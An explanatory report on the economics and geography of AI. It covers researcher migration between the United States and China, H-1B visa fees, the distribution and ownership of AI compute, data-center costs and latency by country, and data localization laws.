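The advantage a country gains from subsidizing its own AI cluster depends partly on how far knowledge travels. If everything Canadian scientists learn moves freely to the United States and China, a Canadian subsidy helps the world but gives Canada no advantage. Goldfarb and Trefler supported public funding for an AI institute in Toronto but asked whether its graduates would stay in Canada and whether companies there would turn their ideas into products. They also noted that policies to create clusters have failed more often than not.

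### What pushes companies elsewhere

High rents and salaries are the usual reasons for an industry to leave an expensive city. These matter less to frontier developers, which spend heavily on compute that costs about the same wherever the researchers work. If a developer spends three dollars on compute for every dollar on staff, moving to a city where its staff costs are 20 percent lower would cut its total costs by only 5 percent. If the new cluster were a tenth the size and Moretti's elasticity were causal, its researchers would produce about 14 percent less, so the developer would lose more than it saved. For a company that spends almost everything on staff, the 20 percent saving would outweigh the 14 percent loss. Companies that build ordinary products on other developers' models will therefore probably leave expensive cities sooner than the developers themselves.

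The most sought-after researchers are not much cheaper to hire in a cheap city, because employers everywhere compete for them. Companies have often gone to where these researchers live. Goldfarb and Trefler observed in 2017 that DeepMind was in London because its lead researcher lived there, and that it opened its first office outside Britain in Edmonton, Canada, because that was home to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Uber opened an AI office in Toronto to hire Raquel Urtasun, a professor at the University of Toronto.

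Such offices can create a new cluster, but they depend on a few people and on decisions at headquarters. DeepMind closed the Edmonton office in 2023. When Urtasun left Uber in 2021, she founded her own company, Waabi, in Toronto, so the city kept the talent.

Taxes can also lead inventors to move. In Murata and Nakajima's simulation, differences in income tax between American states cut local patenting by as much as 65 percent in some places and raised it by as much as 72 percent in others. Almost three-quarters of the overall effect came from top inventors moving. These tax differences mostly move research around within the United States, and it is much easier to change states than countries.

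Governments can keep a national champion at home, even when its costs are higher there, through subsidies, public contracts or protection from foreign rivals. Goldfarb and Trefler compare AI with the passenger jet industry, in which European governments subsidized Airbus for more than four decades and eventually drove the American company McDonnell Douglas out of the market. The subsidies may have been worth the cost to European taxpayers, but only because the industry had room for very few companies and those companies could make large profits. If other governments respond with their own subsidies, all of them can end up worse off.

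China combined a protected home market with a large supply of researchers, many of them trained in the United States. Its share of authors at a major AI conference rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 24 percent in 2017, while the American share fell from 41 to 34 percent. Google's absence left room for Baidu, but Goldfarb and Trefler stress that China's greatest commercial successes in AI came from private companies, not the state-owned firms that had received vast resources. A second center can therefore grow quickly in a country with enough researchers and customers. Smaller countries can subsidize a company just as easily but can't give it such a large home market.

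## Where AI researchers train, move and work

When AI researchers move abroad, they take their know-how with them, which can strengthen an AI cluster in one country and weaken one in another. But emigrants keep working with former colleagues, and some return home, so the country they leave doesn't lose everything they know.

### How trackers find researchers

No government keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts find them through their work. The best-known method starts with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. Analysts sample its accepted papers and record where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. They treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin.

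MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares the 2019 and 2022 conferences in this way. MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank, has since closed. In March 2026 *The Economist* applied the same method to the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers.

The method misses anyone who doesn't publish. A researcher who leaves Berkeley for OpenAI may stop writing papers and drop out of the sample, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing stays in it. Chinese scientists also often need papers at top conferences to be promoted. Counts of NeurIPS papers therefore probably overstate China's share of the world's best researchers. First degrees can also mislead about where researchers come from, since a student from Shanghai who goes to college in Michigan counts as American.

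Other trackers follow a much larger group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people through their research, datasets and models and tracks their moves between countries. The report counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, the next country on its list. But Zeki's data leave out China, so they can't show how many people moved there.

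### From one center to two

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives further figures from the first two NeurIPS samples. Together with the newer analysis, these figures show a rapid change.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
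| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in either country | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Share of Chinese-trained authors working in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |

The two countries' combined share has hardly changed, and the rest of the world still has about 30 percent. Top researchers used to cluster in one country and now cluster in two. The Herfindahl index would show a large drop in concentration, because the two countries' contribution to it fell from about 3,600 to 2,400, but that drop comes from a more even split between them and doesn't help countries such as Brazil or Kenya.

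China's rise has two causes of about equal size. The share of top researchers who started out at Chinese universities rose from 29 to 50 percent, and the share of those researchers who worked in China rose from 37 to 68 percent. Together, these changes raised Chinese-trained researchers working in China from about 11 percent of all authors in 2019 to 34 percent. The first change alone would have raised them to about 19 percent, and the second alone to about 20 percent. American visa policy could have contributed to the second change but hardly to the first.

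The American decline is also only a decline in share. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the United States had about twice as many in 2025 as in 2019, and the number of Chinese-trained authors there more than doubled. They made up about 35 percent of authors at American institutions, as many as those with an American first degree.

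Company staff lists give some idea of what the conference leaves out. *The Economist* looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The contributors include people in marketing and design, so the share among researchers may be higher. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China.

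### Who stays and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-trained researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stay could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Historically, around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term, so this group shows no sign of an exodus.

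*The Economist* found more movement back to China. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned to China by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025. Both results can be right because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already at American institutions in 2019, while the 2025 sample includes younger researchers and people who studied in other countries. The 2025 sample also leaves out those who joined American companies and stopped publishing, which makes the share who returned look larger.

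A few returnees can have a large effect. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot in 2023. Another founded a company, two took senior roles at Chinese technology giants, and five became professors at leading universities, where they can train many more researchers.

DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, relies less on returnees. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Their follow-up, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Because the other 85 authors' affiliations are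 unknown, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent.

Careers spent entirely in China were less common among the company's core researchers. Johnston and Zegart could identify only ten such careers among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, but *The Economist* reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a foreign degree. Both may be true, because someone can spend a year at a foreign university without taking a degree there. In the 2025 study, 24 percent of the authors had ties to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there.

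Johnston and Zegart also found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and they conclude that the United States is failing to keep the people it trains. The figure is poor evidence for that conclusion, because people who write papers for a Chinese company usually live in China. A fair test has to start with researchers in the United States and track who leaves, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. The DeepSeek data better support the claim that China can now staff a leading developer largely with people who never left the country.

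### What migration does to both countries

Jean Calvignac, a French inventor with more than 40 patent filings, moved to North Carolina in 1998 to work on IBM's network processors. He then filed more than 30 further patents and gained over 100 new collaborators, about half of them in French labs. Prato (2025) uses his career to introduce *The Global Race for Talent*, a study of inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States.

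Prato found that after inventors emigrated, they applied for 33 percent more patents per year than similar inventors who stayed. The collaborators they left behind applied for 16 percent more per year than inventors whose own collaborators had not emigrated. A country that loses one inventor therefore needs about six such collaborators, each as productive as the migrant had been, to make up for the lost patents. A top inventor with a large network may leave that many behind, but a new graduate won't.

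Some of these gains might have come without the move. A company may transfer an inventor because a project is going well, and the inventor's colleagues at home may be working on the same project.

Prato estimated the long-run effects using a model of the US and EU economies in which inventors learn from one another. The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, and Congress caps the number of new visas each year for most employers. In the model, doubling the program would eventually raise growth in both economies by 4 percent, which is only 0.05 percentage points because growth is about 1.2 percent a year. A European tax cut just large enough to end the EU's net loss of inventors would raise EU productivity growth by 3 percent for the first 25 years but lower it by 3 percent in the long run, partly because Europeans would learn less from Americans.

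Europe benefits from emigration in this model partly because technologies invented in the leading country eventually become available to the other. This assumption is reasonable for two allies, but it is weaker for frontier AI, because developers keep their best models closed. It is also weaker for the United States and China, because political suspicion makes it harder for emigrants to work with former colleagues.

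Visa limits can also move jobs abroad. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied how American multinationals responded when they couldn't get the H-1B visas they wanted, including after the limit on new visas fell in 2004. For every rejected visa, the average multinational hired 0.4 people at its foreign affiliates, and the most globalized companies hired 0.9. Most of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive jobs were the most affected.

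If AI companies respond in the same way, a visa limit will spread research jobs mainly to countries where large American companies already have offices. A startup whose only office is in San Francisco has no foreign office where it can place a researcher. Even when the jobs move to Toronto or Bengaluru, the American parent company usually owns the results.

### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for certain new H-1B visas. Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled in their favor, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Sorokin found that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorized and struck it down nationwide. In July an appeals court refused to reinstate it, according to Mehta's *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

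In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a similar fee through the ordinary process for making regulations. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would set it at $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, and justifies it as a way to recover the costs of the immigration system. Universities are generally exempt from the limit, so companies would pay most of the fees. In September Trump extended the original order until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The order was still blocked in court, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

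Such a fee would be minor for a frontier developer that pays its best researchers millions of dollars, but significant for a startup that wants to hire a new graduate. The fee could therefore keep out future top researchers more than current ones. Limits on students may have a similar effect, because many Chinese researchers first came to the United States for a doctorate. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

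### Recruitment abroad and measured flows

Other governments are trying to attract the researchers the United States may turn away. China's Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. In May 2025, the European Commission announced €500 million over three years to attract scientists to Europe. Canada's budget of November 2025 included about C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, and the government promised a faster immigration route for holders of US H-1B visas. The United Arab Emirates offers scientists and other specialists ten-year residence visas.

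The net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States had already fallen sharply. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number moving there has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, but the accompanying chart shows arrivals minus departures. If arrivals fell from 1,000 to 600 while departures rose from 100 to 500, net flow would fall by 89 percent, although arrivals would have fallen by only 40 percent.

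The American net inflow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 by 2025. These are 12-month averages, apparently of people per month. If the 80 percent drop refers to the same series, the inflow in 2024 was about 130. Roughly two-thirds of the fall since the peak would then have come before 2025, too early for the visa fee to have caused it.

No other country in the data gained anything close to what the United States lost. In 2025 Britain had a net inflow of about 5 people a month, Saudi Arabia 3 and the United Arab Emirates between 2 and 3. Canada lost 7 a month and Germany 2, though their newest recruitment money came too late to affect these numbers. The main offsetting change was in India, where the net outflow, once much larger, shrank to 17 a month.

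So far, tighter American policy appears to have reduced researchers' mobility more than it has spread them to new places. This fits the longer trend MacroPolo found, in which the share of top researchers working outside their home country fell from 55 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022. The pandemic and better jobs at home probably explain much of that decline, and China's growing appeal would have kept many researchers there regardless of American policy.

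The 2025 figures may exaggerate the fall. If Zeki records a move only when someone next publishes or releases a model, its data will miss the most recent moves, and flows will seem to shrink everywhere at once. The data also can't detect the kind of dispersal Glennon found. If an engineer in Bengaluru can't get a visa and joins an American company's local office instead, the work moves to India without the engineer changing country.

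## Where AI computing is located and why

AI computing is more geographically concentrated than top AI researchers, who now cluster in two countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those two shares contribute about 5,300 points to the Herfindahl index for compute, compared with about 2,400 for NeurIPS authors in 2025.

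### How researchers locate the chips

Few countries make advanced AI chips, so most cross a border before anyone installs them, and customs officials record the shipments. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate uses these records from around the world. Chips that China makes for itself never pass through customs, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production.

Customs forms usually give only a broad product category and a price, so researchers have to infer how much computing power was shipped. The importing and exporting countries can also report different amounts. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on the Malaysian figures could therefore place more than $3 billion of servers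 in the wrong country.

An older method adds up the performance of individual clusters, which are groups of linked chips that can work on one task. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had large scientific supercomputers, had only marginal shares. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the whole European Union below 5 percent. The paper, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization in Washington, argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together.

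The two Chinese figures measure different things, so they don't show that China lost a third of its share in a year and a half. The customs estimate covers everything since 2022, while the cluster list is a snapshot. The cluster list also includes only known sites, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing. The American share is more certain because two quite different methods give nearly the same answer.

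Even a perfect count of chips would miss some differences in their quality. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer chips evidently run agents better than their peak speed suggests, so countries that buy the newest chips are probably further ahead than their share of compute implies.

### Shares of population and output

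How much too high 72 percent is depends on the baseline. The table uses rounded shares of world population and of world output at market exchange rates.

| | Compute | Population | Output | Compute ÷ population | Compute ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4.2% | 26% | 17 | 2.8 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 17% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Africa | 0.6% (all data centers) | 18% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.2 |

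The United States' share of the world's compute is 17 times its share of world population but less than three times its share of world output. Adjusting for local prices lowers its share of output to about 15 percent and raises the second ratio to nearly five. Unadjusted output is the better guide to how much compute a country can afford, because chips cost about the same everywhere.

Africa's figure covers all data-center capacity. Africa's share of AI compute is probably even smaller, because many data centers hold only ordinary servers. Africa has about a thirtieth of the data-center capacity it would have if capacity were distributed by population, and about a fifth of what it would have if capacity were distributed by economic output. Most of the shortfall therefore reflects Africa's lower income, but African countries have little capacity even for their income.

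Compute is more concentrated than either population or economic output. Population is the natural baseline for asking who could be cut off from AI, and output for asking whether compute is more concentrated than business in general. None of these ratios measures how much AI people use.

### Who owns the compute

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The similarity to the 72 percent located in the United States is a coincidence, because these companies also have chips abroad and the United States has many chips that belong to others, such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave.

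American companies together probably own more than 72 percent of the world's AI compute. A rough estimate puts their share at about 81 percent, assuming that they own all the compute in the United States, none in China and 48 percent elsewhere. The 48 percent is the American share that Richardson and colleagues found for data center projects abroad, measured by investment value.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about half the share that the customs estimate places in China. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's ownership count leaves out, explain part of the difference. If they make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, including them would raise the Chinese share to 7 to 8 percent. The two estimates also cover different periods and use different sources.

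Location and ownership also differ in the rest of the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished services. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine of these elements, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern. Its own companies are linked to one element, while four are carried out in the country, including chip packaging and testing.

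State-backed projects have not changed this much so far. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing that governments outside the United States support to serve their national interests. Such projects made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI.

### One of China's largest sites

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

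Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each roof and estimated how much heat those units could remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they could infer the power available for computing, which was 286 megawatts across four buildings. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapor were signs that some buildings were running.

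By August 2026, three of the four buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that their computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, after allowing for racks that are still empty. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100.

The estimate involves many steps, so it is uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Another building should bring Horinger to about 141,000 by early 2028, but Colossus 2 may also have grown by then.

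Horinger is limited more by chips than by electricity, because US export controls restrict both the chips China can buy and those it can make. China generated almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Huawei's chips also provide less computing power per megawatt. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from a megawatt, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gets up to about 1,250, if each of its Nvidia chips counts as 2.5 H100s.

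### What a data center costs in different countries

A company that can buy all the chips it wants still has to decide where to put them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. The model accounts for construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus what the site is worth at the end. In the United States, the total value is about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if conditions got worse.

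| Change to a US data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines at twice the price | $168 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million |

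Delay costs so much because a data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The owner can still earn some of the postponed revenue, since the chips run for years once they start, but money that arrives a year later is worth less. A company that develops its own models also falls behind competitors while it waits.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters more than anything else a government can influence. That ranking depends partly on the size of the changes they chose to compare. A year's delay costs only about a fifth more than a doubling of electricity prices, and those prices can differ between countries by more than a factor of two. The losses also rise unevenly, with the first six months of delay costing $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general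 pattern.

Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data center, and their price is similar around the world, so cheap land and labor save little. Construction costs are much lower in India than in the United States, but India still ranks below it because projects take longer in India.

### Waiting for power

A new data center takes an estimated 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the wait is for a connection to the electricity grid. Getting connected can take up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and in northern Virginia, which already has many data centers, and under three in Malaysia. In North America, delivery of large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, takes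 more than two years.

Some companies avoid the grid queue by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. In the United States, this can let a data center open a year or more sooner. Self-generated power costs more than grid power in most places and adds to pollution. The largest turbines also now take two to three years to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without this option, American projects would take about as long as German ones.

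Their timelines start only once a project has its major permits, so they leave out much of what delays projects in some countries. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. These two periods may start at different stages of a project, but a developer has to wait through every stage.

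### A comparison between countries

Germany ranks last of the ten countries. Its timeline is 18 months longer than the United States'. A delay of that length would cost an American data center $877 million, or about 9 percent of its value. If electricity also cost twice the US price, the loss would rise to about 13 percent.

The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the United States. Its projects open only two months sooner, which is worth about $120 million, or 1.2 percent, so most of its advantage must come from lower costs or taxes, despite the heat.

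War could easily erase that lead. The ranking leaves out the recent conflict between the United States and Iran. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi, and war insurance in the Gulf costs an estimated $5 million per $100 million of coverage, 19 times what it did before. With a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and more expensive insurance, a data center in the UAE would be worth 1.7 percent less than one in the United States. In a longer war it would be worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE would fall to sixth place.

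The cost of capital could matter even more, but the comparison leaves it out by assuming that a hyperscaler pays from its own cash flow. A smaller company would have to borrow. On a $4 billion data center, an interest rate of 12 percent instead of 7 costs an extra $200 million in the first year. Electricity for 100 megawatts costs about $66 million a year at the model's American price, so free power would offset only a third of that. Borrowing costs probably hurt poor countries most, because lenders there usually charge more. They also favor the largest American companies, which can build almost anywhere without a loan.

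The gaps between the leading countries are small. A one-year delay would lower the value by 5.5 percent and move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A 5 percent rise in revenue would raise it by 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's advantage.

Gaps this small can't easily explain why 72 percent of compute is in one country. A company might put everything in the best location even if it is only slightly better, but only while that location has room. Epoch AI attributes the American lead largely to the dominance of big technology companies, most of which are American. These companies have experience with American utilities, courts and contractors, and their home market is large. If that explanation is right, the location of compute depends mostly on who buys the chips, and much of it could move at a modest cost if building in the United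 States became slow enough.

### Whether users need a data center nearby

Users have less influence on location than one might expect. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a data center is 10,000 kilometers away, a request and its reply cover 20,000 kilometers, which takes at least 100 milliseconds:

2 × 10,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.1 seconds

This delay is called latency. By the same calculation, it is at least 63 milliseconds between Nairobi and Frankfurt and 120 between Sydney and San Francisco. Real connections are slower, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds time.

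Several kinds of AI work can run on distant computers without much added delay. A chatbot might take ten seconds to write a long answer. If distance delays the first word by a tenth of a second, the total wait grows by only 1 percent, because the remaining words follow in a continuous stream. An AI agent that fixes software may exchange messages with a distant computer 200 times in an hour, which adds 20 seconds at a tenth of a second per exchange. Translating documents, summarizing records and analyzing scans can also tolerate delays of this size.

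Delay matters more in spoken conversation, where people usually reply after about a fifth of a second, so a delay of 100 milliseconds takes up half of that gap. A data center on the same continent or a nearby one is usually close enough. Some machines need faster responses. A car at 100 kilometers an hour travels almost three meters in a tenth of a second, so its braking system needs a chip on board. Relying on a data center, even one across town, wouldn't be safe.

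Training is even less tied to users, because nobody is waiting for an answer. The chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly, so they have to be close together, but the cluster can be wherever power is available. This is why a small city in Texas can have one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues list fast connections to plentiful compute among the benefits of hosting it. For most current uses, this is a weak reason to build data centers at home, since a few regional centers could serve the whole world with little noticeable delay. Governments have stronger reasons, such as keeping data under their own laws and preventing anyone abroad from cutting them off. Remote service also depends on undersea cables, and a ship's anchor can disconnect a country that has only one or two of them.

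### Announced projects in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

Many countries have plans for very large data centers. Epoch AI's 2025 cluster data include these projects, with very rough estimates of their eventual compute.

| Planned project | Power | H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 20 million | 2030 |
| Southwest South Korea | 3 GW | 5.1 million | 2028 |
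| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | 5.1 million | 2031 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 0.5 GW | 1.5 million | 2030 |
| Fluidstack, France | 1 GW | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| Reliance, India | 1 GW | 1.1 million | 2027 |

Together, the six projects would have about 34 million H100-equivalents. The world had roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates that China had about 2 million and that this was about a tenth of the total. If built as planned, the projects could greatly change where AI computing is located.

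However, the world total will grow from 20 million. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months. If the total doubled only once a year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and the six projects together would make up about 5 percent of it. If it grew 40 percent a year, it would reach only about 108 million, and the six would make up almost a third. But a slowdown that severe would probably mean weak demand, and companies would then cancel some of these projects.

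In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than either the French or the Indian project would have when complete.

Announced plans also don't always lead quickly to working data centers. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories", but a year later nobody had begun to build one. The Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers appear to have less compute combined than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. South Korea had a plan for 3 gigawatts but no large AI site known to be operating.

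American plans take time as well. Abilene was using just over 200 megawatts in December 2025, about a tenth of the 2.2 gigawatts planned for 2027. The American list also includes a rumored 5-gigawatt Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as unlikely. A fair comparison has to discount plans in every country, and more heavily where construction hasn't started.

There aren't enough chips for all of these plans to succeed at once. In 2026 chip production began to limit how much AI computing could be built, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. While the shortage lasts, chips sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to Texas, and a data center with power but no chips adds nothing to a country's share of AI computing. The largest buyers have an advantage, and America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters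 in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide.

Of the six projects, the Abu Dhabi campus could shift the most compute to another country, but it would shift much less control. G42, an Emirati AI company, is to build the campus and run it with several American companies, and OpenAI is to use part of it. Europe's plans are too small and too slow to raise its share much before 2030. A larger change could come if local opposition and crowded grids delay enough projects in the United States. American companies would then have good reason to build more in Canada, Finland or India, which would spread compute across more countries without changing who owns it.

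## Data localization and state-backed domestic computing

Governments can bring AI computing into their countries even when companies would rather build elsewhere. They can forbid companies to send certain data abroad, so that it has to be processed domestically. They can also pay for domestic data centers and models, usually under the name "sovereign AI".

### Laws on where data may go

Data localization laws range from a duty to store data in the country to a complete ban on sending it abroad. Since 2020, Türkiye has required social networks with more than a million daily users there to store those users' data in local data centers, according to the OECD (2026). A storage rule like this doesn't by itself stop a company from using the data abroad. India's central bank has a stricter rule for domestic payments. A company may process them abroad but must store the data only in India.

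Other laws require local processing as well. Hungary's state and local government bodies may process data only on systems inside the country, and Pakistan's financial regulators bar banks from running their core systems on foreign clouds (Geist, 2026, *The Global Battle for Data Control*). Kazakhstan has banned the transfer of personal data abroad since 2016.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies send personal data abroad if people keep their rights over it, and Thailand and Nigeria have adopted similar rules. China requires companies to keep broad classes of data in the country and restricts what they may send out, though a standard contract has let them send some personal information abroad since 2023. It also bars foreign companies from selling cloud computing directly, so they have to work through a Chinese partner.

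Laws that set conditions on sending data abroad may lead companies to move few computers. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) traced which servers respond when Europeans browse popular websites and found that most of the browsing data stays in the EU, with more exceptions in some regions. But companies also put servers near users for speed, and the study could not separate this effect from the law's.

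In 2025, 46 of the 129 countries in the OECD's data required local storage of some data, and the number with storage or processing rules had nearly doubled in a decade. ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), from a Washington think tank that opposes these laws, counted 62 countries with localization rules, up from 35 in 2017. The two organizations evidently define localization differently, so the growth within each count is more informative than a comparison of their totals. The OECD's *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* found that more than two-thirds of the 100 measures in force in early 2023 were strict, combining local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad.

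### What the laws mean for an AI service

Suppose a hospital wants a foreign AI company to summarize its patient records. If the law only sets conditions on transfers, the company signs a privacy contract and runs its model wherever it likes. If the law requires a local copy, the company also rents some storage in the country, which is cheap. If the law bars the records from leaving, the company has to run the model on chips in the country. If it also wants to improve the model with those records, it has to fine-tune the model there and maintain a separate version for that country.

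Large developers already offer some data localization. OpenAI, for example, lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

In a small market, the company may leave. If running a large model reliably takes at least 64 chips, and each rents for $3 an hour, the chips cost about $1.7 million a year, however few people use the service. At $240 a year per subscriber, the company needs about 7,000 subscribers to cover the chips alone. A country with 2,000 subscribers would bring in $480,000, so the company would do better to withdraw, even though it could have served those customers profitably from abroad.

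Larger markets also lose some efficiency. If two countries on opposite sides of the world each need 1,000 chips by day and 200 by night, one shared data center can serve both with 1,200. Two separate ones need 2,000, or 67 percent more.

Losing access to data can also make a service worse. LinkedIn began training its generative AI on members' data in August 2024, then stopped using data from Hong Kong until November 2025. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) found that the restriction made it harder for workers and employers to find each other. A localization law might do less harm, because it would still let LinkedIn train on the data inside Hong Kong.

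### AI apps and data rules before chatbots

The most detailed evidence on AI and data rules comes from mobile apps. In *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, Sun and Trefler (2023) studied 35,575 popular apps from 2015 to 2020. When someone in Nigeria uses a British app, Britain is exporting a service, so they measured exports by each app's average monthly users abroad. Most of the apps had more users abroad than at home.

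Developers rarely disclose which apps use AI, so Sun and Trefler inferred it from the 63,679 AI patents owned by developers in their data. They used BERT, a Google language model, to score how similar each app's description was in subject to the text of each patent. An app's AI score is the sum of its similarity to its own developer's patents, leaving out weak matches. Apps known to contain deep-learning software tended to score high, and the results disappeared when the researchers replaced the similarity scores with random ones.

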